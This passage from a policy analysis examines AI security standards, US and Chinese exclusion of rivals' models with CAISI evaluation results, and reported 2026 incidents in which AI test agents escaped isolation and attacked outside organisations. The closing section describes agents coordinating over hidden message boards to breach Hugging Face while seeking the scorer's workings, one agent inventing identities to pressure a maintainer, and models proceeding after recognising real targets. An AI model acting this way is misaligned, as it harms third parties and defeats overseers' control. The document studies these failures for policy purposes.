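The reference to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful test of the vehicle thesis. The framework deals with severe risks from a model's abilities, including its ability to act autonomously, but none of the provisions under the principle that cites it requires anyone to test for those abilities. A security standard can therefore cite a safety document without adopting its safety content.

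Citations can also understate influence. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Exchange Charter* says that anyone may copy the Exchange's text without credit, and that the project aims "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". A committee could therefore copy whole paragraphs from the Exchange without citing it.

### Influence through people

The people involved are better evidence of influence than the citations. John Sotiropoulos, who wrote Britain's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, also co-leads OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. The guide refers readers to the AI Exchange, ATLAS and a NIST document for complete lists of attacks. ETSI's TR 104 128 is a version of this guide. Officials checked each draft, and the data protection regulator also reviewed the guide, according to the NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*.

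Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange, took its material into the European and international committees, at first as a Dutch delegate to the CEN and CENELEC group on AI security. Van der Veer (2024) wrote in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, a message to OWASP's board, that some participants didn't take OWASP seriously because it wasn't an official standards body. OWASP applied for official liaison status in January 2024, and the national members approved it in a six-week vote. For about $700 a year per working group, OWASP can read drafts, submit text and attend meetings, but van der Veer doesn't mention a right to vote.

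OWASP has used this access. The Exchange's contributor page credits 17 people with reviewing the AI Act's draft security standard during its public enquiry in the summer of 2026. They include employees of OpenAI, the banks BNP Paribas and UBS, and the defence company L3Harris.

It is harder to establish how much of OWASP's text survived. The OWASP AI Exchange claims to have "shaped" ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft AI Act standard. SANS (2025), a security training company, announced on 1 July 2025 that it would combine its guidelines with the Exchange's, and that the content "feeds straight into" both the AI Act and ISO/IEC 27090. But the public enquiry on ISO/IEC 27090 closed eight days later, so any new controls from the partnership came too late to have much effect on that standard, though the Exchange's older material had a better chance of influencing it.

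The AI Act standard also passed through several bodies after OWASP's early contribution. In February 2025 van der Veer told the board that the working group had approved the text and sent it to the Commission and EU countries for comment. The formal public enquiry opened 15 months later, so the drafters had plenty of time to rewrite the text. In the same message he proposed a publicity campaign presenting OWASP as a leader in "pragmatic" standards. OWASP benefits from being seen as influential, so its own claims need checking against successive drafts.

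### Whether the groups stay within security

The AI Exchange's charter limits its scope to threats to AI systems, though it notes that some of these threats indirectly create threats by AI. A strict reading excludes the agent that found an administrator's password and deleted customer records, because nobody attacked the agent.

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications does cover that agent, under the heading "excessive agency". Sotiropoulos's guide defines this as a system's ability to make decisions or take actions "beyond its intended scope", which can happen without an attacker. OWASP divides the problem into excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. A company following this advice would ask whether the agent needed a delete function, which accounts it could use, and whether someone should approve each deletion.

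An industry security list brought misbehaviour without an attacker into official guidance, which is good evidence for the vehicle thesis. But the category's remedies, like other limits on access, don't reveal a model's aims or help with the biased hiring tool. The category is also limited because its definition is in the optional guide, and EN 304 223 doesn't use the term.

The same guide covers bias, which the code leaves out, for a different reason. Sotiropoulos included "certain aspects" of bias, copyright and harmful use, arguing that they often stem from poor security or get worse because of it. That argument doesn't apply to the hiring tool, which learned its bias from genuine records.

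More recent work on the Exchange has also moved towards safety. One contributor added a staged process for agent actions that can't be undone, and another used the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example in the advice on isolating agents.

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, has gone further by putting AI security and AI safety in one framework. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. They define AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly and in line with human values. They argue that the two belong together because attackers combine safety and security attacks, for instance by using one prompt injection to get past a content filter and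 steal training data.

The framework has two parts. The first describes attacks in increasing detail, from 19 attacker objectives through 40 techniques to 112 subtechniques. For example, an attacker whose objective is to hijack a system's goal might use the technique of direct prompt injection. The second part lists 25 categories of harmful content that users might enter or a system might produce.

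Cisco's framework covers less of safety than its definition of the term suggests. All 19 objectives are an attacker's, and the 25 categories concern content, so an agent that deletes the wrong records on its own initiative doesn't fit well in either part. Cisco's definition of security could cover this case, since Chang and colleagues say accountability requires an agent's actions to be "transparent, auditable, and controllable". But they don't treat accidental overreach as systematically as they treat attacks.

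Chang and colleagues also compared Cisco's framework, which they wrote, with others on seven points, including content safety and coverage of several agents working together. They gave Cisco's framework full marks on all seven points and no other framework full marks on more than one. OWASP and ATLAS each got a "No" for content safety, which is broadly fair to ATLAS but harsh on OWASP, whose current Top 10 includes misinformation. The five references to Cisco in EN 304 223 are not endorsements of this framework, because they cite an older Cisco document.

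The Frontier Model Forum covers a broader range of issues than the security groups but has a narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to work on the safety and security of the most advanced models, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum, which its members fund, publishes reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities and deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. It also helps members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Its work is more relevant to loss of control than most of OWASP's, but a company buying a hiring tool would find little in it to put in a contract.

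Five of those six companies were also founding sponsors of CoSAI. They kept the Forum going after starting this separate security group, which counts against a simple version of the crowding-out thesis but doesn't show how they divided their money and staff. EN 304 223 doesn't cite the Forum, but this is weak evidence of neglect because the lists date mostly from early 2024, when the Forum was about six months old and had published little.

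### Speed, expertise and vendor interests

The groups' clearest advantage is speed. Contributors to the AI Exchange can describe a new attack without waiting for a ballot, and the Exchange grew from about 200 pages in July 2025 to 383 by the autumn of 2026. ISO/IEC 27090, by comparison, took at least 46 months.

However, frequent changes make a document harder to enforce. ETSI cites the Exchange without a date, which under ETSI's rules means the latest version. Two assessors who consulted it a year apart might therefore find different advice. This matters little while the reference is optional, but if a contract required a supplier to follow the Exchange without naming a version, the supplier's duties could change without either party agreeing.

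The groups also bring expertise that formal committees lack. Van der Veer told OWASP's board that CEN and CENELEC had needed outside help with AI security, which is plausible given how late the AI Act standards are. But few experts seem to be involved. Van der Veer works on the Exchange, ISO/IEC 27090 and the AI Act standard, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *Connect with us*. Any agreement among the three documents may therefore reflect the views of the same few people more than independent judgments. National bodies still had to vote on ISO/IEC 27090, which gave others a chance to object.

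Many of the experts work for companies with something to sell. The OWASP AI Exchange lists three sponsors, all of which sell AI security products or training, and it offers sponsors the chance to help develop "standards, and regulations". One reviewer of the AI Act standard works for Straiker, which appears to be the Exchange's gold sponsor, although the sponsor page spells the name differently. Kainos publicised its employee's work on the British guide. CoSAI's sponsorship has also shifted towards security vendors. By its first anniversary it had six new premier sponsors, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles*, and five of them were security companies.

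To limit abuse, the Exchange tells contributors not to promote commercial products and to disclose any connection with the tools or articles they cite. Vendors also take part in formal bodies such as ETSI. The more serious problem is probably that vendors' interests affect which subjects get attention. A vendor can sell a filter for harmful content or a monitor for agents, which may explain why Cisco and two of the Exchange's sponsors advertise safety along with security. Safety work that leads to a product can do well in these groups, but work that protects people who aren't customers, such as rejected job applicants, may get less attention.

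The applicants also have no one to represent them in these groups. None of the employers listed on the Exchange's contributor page is recognisably a consumer, labour or civil rights organisation. CoSAI's sponsors have seats on its board, but people affected by AI systems have no seat or vote in that capacity. Formal standards bodies don't give them a vote either. However, EU law requires the European standards organisations to help consumer and social groups take part, and the national bodies that vote are supposed to consult more widely than a vendor would.

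Wider consultation doesn't guarantee a different result. DSIT kept bias out of its code despite a public consultation, though the OWASP volunteer who wrote the guide included some material on it. Free access also helps outsiders. A trade union can read the whole AI Exchange and propose a change at no cost, but it would have to buy ISO/IEC 27090 to read it. However, the Exchange's leaders could reject the union's proposal, and the union would have no vote on the decision.

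## Security requirements that exclude rivals' models

The standards and guidance described so far apply to any developer that uses them, regardless of nationality. But since January 2025, the United States has restricted some AI models because a Chinese company made them, and China has restricted American chips. Both governments give security as the reason.

### Rules on properties and rules on origin

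A property-based rule concerns what a model or its supplier does. One example is the limit on an AI system's permissions in EN 304 223. Another would be a requirement that agents resist hijacking, in which hostile text diverts an agent from its user's task. An origin-based rule concerns who made the model or where it was made, such as a ban on models from named countries. A rule is origin-based if it would treat an identical model differently had a company in an allied country released it and run it in the same way.

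Officials can also choose or apply a neutral test in a way that makes rivals' models fail. They might set the pass mark after seeing the scores, or test only foreign models. On paper, such a rule depends on a model's properties and not on who made it, so outsiders can recognise the exclusion only if they know how officials chose the test and which other models they tested.

In September 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, issued a contract clause based mostly on a product's properties rather than its origin. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), suppliers of language models that handle government data must meet requirements for deleting data and reporting incidents and changes, even if another company controls the model. They must also disclose foreign-government modifications, which addresses concerns about origin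 without banning anyone.

### How the United States excluded DeepSeek

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in the United States in late January 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The article compares officials' concerns about DeepSeek with those behind an earlier rule against Huawei equipment. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency banned DeepSeek in January and that the Commerce Department told its staff in March not to use it.

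In April the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. The committee also alleged that DeepSeek slanted its answers towards Communist Party propaganda and had probably copied American models unlawfully. Any copying may have harmed DeepSeek's competitors, but it wouldn't make the product less secure for users.

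| Measure | What it excludes | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans by individual agencies | DeepSeek | First ones in January 2025 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Listed models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, in federal agencies | Introduced in June 2025, apparently not enacted |
| Defense act for 2026, Section 1532 | DeepSeek and High-Flyer AI, in defense systems and contracts | Law since December 2025 |
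| Defense act for 2026, Section 6604 | DeepSeek, in intelligence systems | Law since December 2025 |
| Homeland Security order | DeepSeek and products built on it, in civilian agencies | In force |
| House committees' proposals | All Chinese-developed models, in federal systems and contracts | Recommendation only |

The prohibition in Section 1532 names only DeepSeek, High-Flyer and entities tied to High-Flyer, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. For other companies based in the four countries, the secretary of defense is required only to "consider" guidance, and only for AI that he determines is a national security risk. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026)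 both describe the prohibition more broadly, as covering AI companies from China generally. The ban extends to any "successor" to DeepSeek's models, so a future version would be illegal in defense systems even if it resisted hijacking better than every American model. The secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and testing.

The No Adversarial AI Act would have a federal council list models from the four countries. Profit by Pakistan Today's *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to ban Chinese AI from federal use* (2025) reports that a model could come off the list if someone proved that no foreign adversary controlled it. Fixing the model's security flaws wouldn't be enough. The bill seems to have stalled, since two House committee chairmen were still calling for a general ban in November 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they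 also wanted Chinese models removed from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies in the summer of 2026. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) dates the order to 24 July, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter to 26 June. DHS did not publish the order until October. Many contractors that find DeepSeek in their work for civilian agencies must report it within three business days. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of War and the director of national intelligence issued parallel orders without giving reasons.

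DHS's reasons were that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the government can demand it, and collects personal information that could identify users. DHS also said that researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app and that the models themselves might contain malware.

Most of these reasons concern DeepSeek's app and hosted service. But DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so an American company can run a copy on its own servers without sending prompts to China. The DHS order still covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Of these reasons, only the possibility of something hidden in the model applies to a product that runs its own copy.

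### CAISI's 2025 evaluation

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI, the renamed American safety institute, to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and in September 2025 CAISI published a technical evaluation of DeepSeek's. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies.

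| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | The same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
| Political narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |
| Software and cyber tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks |
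| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance |

CAISI ran the hijacking tests in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The tests measure properties of the models, as a security standard needs to, and the gaps between models are too large for a buyer to ignore.

The policy conclusion drawn from the tests is weaker. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the report a comparison with "adversary AI" and said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Tests on three models from one company can't show that relying on foreign AI in general is dangerous or shortsighted. In Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) quoted the phrase "adversary AI" in its second paragraph, after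 listing the findings.

The choice of measures is also open to criticism. NIST's announcement gives the hijacking result as a ratio, so a 12-fold gap could mean 1% against 12% or 5% against 60%. The political test counted only the rival government's claims. The jailbreaking result applies to the model as tested, but companies that deploy it can add their own filters.

A neutral rule can also exclude a rival, as the jailbreaking figures show. A 50% limit on successful jailbreaks would have failed DeepSeek's most secure model, while the American models' average would have passed. A 5% limit would also have failed at least one American model. Congress avoided having to choose a limit by naming the company.

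### Later evaluations

CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in November 2025. The model was only modestly more capable than DeepSeek V3.1. When tested in Chinese, it agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% in English.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated overall ability with a method from educational testing. It treats each AI model as a student with ability $\theta_i$ and each task as an exam question with difficulty $\delta_j$, so that the chance of success is

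$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

On CAISI's rescaled version of $\theta$, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were more than 12 times V4's. CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months.

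This evaluation addresses some of the criticism of the earlier one. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results and included tests that developers couldn't have trained on. It also found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, whereas the 2025 announcement had presented DeepSeek as the more expensive choice.

The British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. In another test of 41 tasks, it never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average.

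K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That matters more for K3 than for a hosted model, because people who download the weights can run it without the developer monitoring its use. But the institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the assessment doesn't show how much better those safeguards work than K3's.

### China's restrictions on American technology

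China excluded an American supplier on security grounds well before DeepSeek became famous. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the memory chip maker Micron. The regulator said a review had found serious network security risks, but it published no technical evidence. Many analysts saw the decision as retaliation for American export controls.

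In July 2025 the same regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with those export controls. The regulator cited calls in Congress for advanced chips to include location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The Chinese worry had some basis, since the operator of a Chinese data centre would see a tracking feature that helps Washington enforce export controls as a vulnerability. The worry is also hard to separate from Beijing's wish to build up its own chip industry.

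China has less need to formally exclude American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there. A foreign developer launching a public chatbot in China would have to register it and pass the content tests in GB/T 45654, the Chinese standard for generative AI. Chinese companies face the same requirements, but a model trained to discuss Chinese politics freely would have trouble passing the tests.

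CAISI penalises a model for repeating the Chinese Communist Party's claims, while the Chinese standard penalises it for content that Beijing considers subversive. A developer could do reasonably well on both by making the model answer differently in each language, as Kimi K2 Thinking did. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to China's leading models.

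### Security reasons and commercial ones

Rules based on a supplier's country of origin are sensible when the risk comes from the laws that supplier must obey. Even if DeepSeek ran its service perfectly, it would still have to hand over American officials' prompts if Chinese authorities demanded them, and no test of the model would reveal this. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) lists Belgium, Italy and Taiwan among the governments that barred officials from using DeepSeek. Few of these governments have a leading AI developer to protect, so protectionism is a poor explanation for their bans.

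Hidden behaviour is harder to assess. Someone could train a model to act normally until it meets a particular phrase, and an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would probably miss it. Publishing the weights doesn't solve this, because nobody can yet work out from them what a model has been trained to do. But Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of backdoors in Chinese models.

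Semafor also describes an experiment in which CTGT, an American AI company, trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. A DeepSeek model had denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but the new model answered that the evidence showed the camps existed. This suggests that developers can use a Chinese model without inheriting its censorship, though it doesn't rule out other hidden traits.

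Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, criticises the November report from the House committees for being vague about the risks. The committees warned that ordinary evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models, and he replies that this is true of any AI system. He finds it reassuring that the delivery company DoorDash treats its models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. DoorDash also checks model files with cryptographic hashes, which show whether a file has changed since it was published but can't reveal a backdoor that was there from the start.

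Dependence on Chinese suppliers is a more concrete concern. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Cursor, a coding company that built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees it was exploring a phase-out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. If Beijing restricted access, Cursor could keep the weights it had already downloaded but might not get the next version.

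The same figures support the protectionism objection, because American developers would gain customers if the government removed cheaper competitors. After Kimi K3's release, the Treasury secretary and the White House science adviser complained mainly that Chinese companies had stolen from American ones by training on their models' outputs, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The newsletter argued that the government should act for national security reasons, citing weaker Chinese safety practices and the spread of dangerous capabilities through open weights. That argument would apply equally to an American company that released a dangerous model's weights.

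The administration has also relaxed its security judgments when they got in the way of diplomacy. OODA Loop's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, summarising Reuters, reports that officials had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for a trade blacklist, but the government held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Diplomatic tensions have no bearing on whether DeepSeek is a security risk. China's foreign ministry similarly accused Washington of "over-generalization of national security" over the DHS order, a criticism that could also be made of the Micron decision.

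### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also distinguish between a product's properties and its origin. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers mandatory rules on the characteristics of goods. Governments may not use such rules to treat imports worse than similar domestic products, or to restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires. National security is one of the aims the agreement lists. A rule that pursues a listed aim and follows a relevant international standard is presumed, unless shown otherwise, not to restrict trade unnecessarily. A government that based its requirements on ISO/IEC 27090 would therefore find them easier to defend than one that invented its own test.

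The agreement also covers rules that don't single out a country but mainly hurt foreign producers. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on flavoured cigarettes that exempted menthol. The law named no country, but most of the clove cigarettes it banned came from Indonesia, while most menthol cigarettes were American. A jailbreaking limit that only Chinese models failed could face a similar challenge. The United States could defend the limit by showing that it reflected a real difference in risk.

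The existing DeepSeek bans mostly fall outside these rules, because the agreement exempts governments' specifications for their own purchases. A separate WTO agreement covers government purchasing, but it applies only among members that have joined it, and China applied in 2007 but has not joined. The rules on technical barriers also apply to goods, and an online chatbot is more like a service. The legal question would become more pressing if Congress told private electricity companies to remove Chinese models, as the House committees' proposal on critical infrastructure might require.

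The United States would then probably rely on the WTO's security exception, which lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". The United States says each government decides for itself when the exception applies. A panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, and other panels rejected the US security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022. The United States appealed the 2022 rulings to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. In practice, trade law therefore does little to stop either government from excluding the other's technology.

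### What exclusion does to safety content

An origin ban doesn't require testing, so an agency that removes DeepSeek can install an American model without checking whether it behaves better. The agent that found an administrator's password and deleted customer records could have run on a model from any country, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

CAISI's evaluations do involve testing, but the published findings cover only part of what matters for safety.

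| Model tested | Ability | Hijacking | Help with harmful requests | Party narratives | Misbehaviour without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Cyber only | No | Cyber only | No | No |

The tests of how models respond to harmful requests overlap with safety, because the people at risk are mostly outside the system. CAISI reported no hijacking results for DeepSeek's V4, so a buyer can't tell whether the company has fixed the worst problem found in 2025. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure agents that pursue misaligned objectives, but none of its findings on Chinese models addresses that question. Evidence that a rival's model is weaker or easier to hijack may be enough to compare the two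 countries' models or justify exclusion.

A law that excludes rivals' models can also set broader requirements. The defense act that banned DeepSeek requires a Pentagon security policy covering data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access, regardless of who developed the AI. Section 6603 addresses safety more directly, calling for policies on testing standards for common uses of AI in intelligence work, including tests of safety and fairness. Lawfare expected the act's AI provisions to reshape both AI safety and competition with China. These requirements give the vehicle thesis some support, but they apply to defense and intelligence agencies and would not cover, for example, an employer with a biased hiring tool.

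The Department of War also found an American developer, Anthropic, to be a supply chain risk under the 2018 act that DHS used against DeepSeek. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in September 2026. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court didn't require hostile intent. The court accepted that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company couldn't alter the model after delivery. It also found that the department's order arose from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had no connection to its public advocacy on AI safety.

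Developers train models to refuse some instructions, and a customer may see those refusals as protection or as a defect. If the ruling lets a department treat such training as a security risk, suppliers have a reason to remove limits that a safety standard might require. However, the ruling concerned one contract dispute, and another court had rejected a related order against Anthropic under a narrower law.

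Exclusion can weaken joint standards by making compliance less worthwhile. A Chinese developer can't regain access to American agencies by meeting ISO/IEC 27090, so it has less reason to help improve the standard, though it still has customers elsewhere, including in the EU, whose AI laws mostly set property-based requirements. Distrust could matter more, as it did when SC 27 rejected the NSA's ciphers. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge. American delegates may be less willing to share details of attacks with experts from those companies.

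ISO/IEC 27090 was published despite the exclusions, six days before DHS published its order, but most of the drafting took place before relations over AI models became this bad. Cooperation will be harder on SC 27's planned work to extend the Common Criteria to AI. Delegates will have to agree on how laboratories should evaluate AI products, and governments may then have to decide whether to trust a rival country's laboratory results.

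## The 2026 agent break-ins as a test of security standards

Excluding a rival country's models doesn't protect against agents built at home. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that American AI agents under test had acted against outside organisations without permission. No outsider had hijacked the agents, so these cases help show whether a standard written mainly to stop human attackers would restrain an AI system that breaks in on its own initiative.

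### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out safeguards that it includes in the versions its customers use. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

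The agents bypassed both limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents left messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and used flaws in that service to reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took login credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

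METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

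METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automated scorer worked. They had less need to steal answers because they had already found a way to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Most joined anyway because they thought it would help the group, but a few refused.

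METR's report is the best independent account of the attack, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read roughly 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies were adequate, and the main evidence on those subjects comes from OpenAI itself.

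Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym tests, but they advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity knocked out the package service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later, before the managers responsible had understood what the message board meant. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

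OpenAI then stopped the tests and locked away the model that had done most of the damage. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It has since tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

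### What Anthropic and AISI found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left a connection open.

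Anthropic considers the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits a model that thinks a real company is part of an exercise, but the three models involved behaved differently as evidence mounted that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, but the differences suggest that the harm from a badly configured test depends partly on the model.

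AISI ran 122 tests on seven models. In 10 of the tests, according to its *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

| Model | Test runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
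|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had to escape from anything.

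### A security breach for one company and a safety failure for another

Hugging Face suffered an ordinary security breach. Intruders took its data, and it had to shut them out and replace its credentials, as it would have after a human attack. For OpenAI, the same events were misbehaviour without an attacker, because its own system caused them. Qi and colleagues' distinction between protecting a system and protecting outsiders fits the two cases fairly well, whereas the result of Lin and colleagues' test depends on whether an AI agent can intend an attack.

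People who deal with agent break-ins have not settled on a label for them. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, uses the term "genie behavior". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit existing categories of safety or security incident. It is adding a procedure for misalignment to its incident plan.

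The classification matters because if a company's security team handles only outside attacks and its safety team only what models tell users, neither may feel responsible for an agent that attacks a third party. OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem in May, June and early July, but nobody with the power to stop the tests connected them.

### Applying EN 304 223 to OpenAI

EN 304 223 is voluntary, but it is still worth asking what would have happened if OpenAI had followed it.

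OpenAI might have argued that the standard didn't apply to its tests. ETSI states in the scope clause that the document is not designed for academics who create and test AI systems only for research "which are not going to be deployed". OpenAI is a company, so the exemption doesn't literally cover it, but the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, because OpenAI offers it to outside users.

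If the standard did apply, several provisions were relevant.

| Provision | Force | How it might have helped | Its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6: Permissions | Required | OpenAI might not have given many agents the same login to the package service | The agents later took access that nobody had granted |
| 5.2.2-3: Separate environments | Required | Stricter separation might have kept agents away from shared services | It covers development and tuning, and doesn't mention evaluation |
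| 5.2.2-5: Incident plan | Required | A well-tested plan might have led staff to stop the tests in June | It doesn't specify when to stop a system or who decides |
| 5.4.2-1: Logging | Required | Records helped investigators reconstruct the attack | A log doesn't stop an attack if nobody reads it |
| 5.4.2-2: Log analysis | Recommended | Staff might have seen the agents' plans before the break-in | Optional |
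| 5.1.4-1: Human oversight | Recommended | Someone could have intervened during the tests | Optional |

The shared login is the best example of where a requirement might have prevented some of the trouble. In May the agents used it to set up their first message board without exploiting any flaw. Provision 5.1.2-6 requires a risk assessment of the permissions a company grants, and a careful assessor could have asked what thousands of agents might do with a place where they could all leave files.

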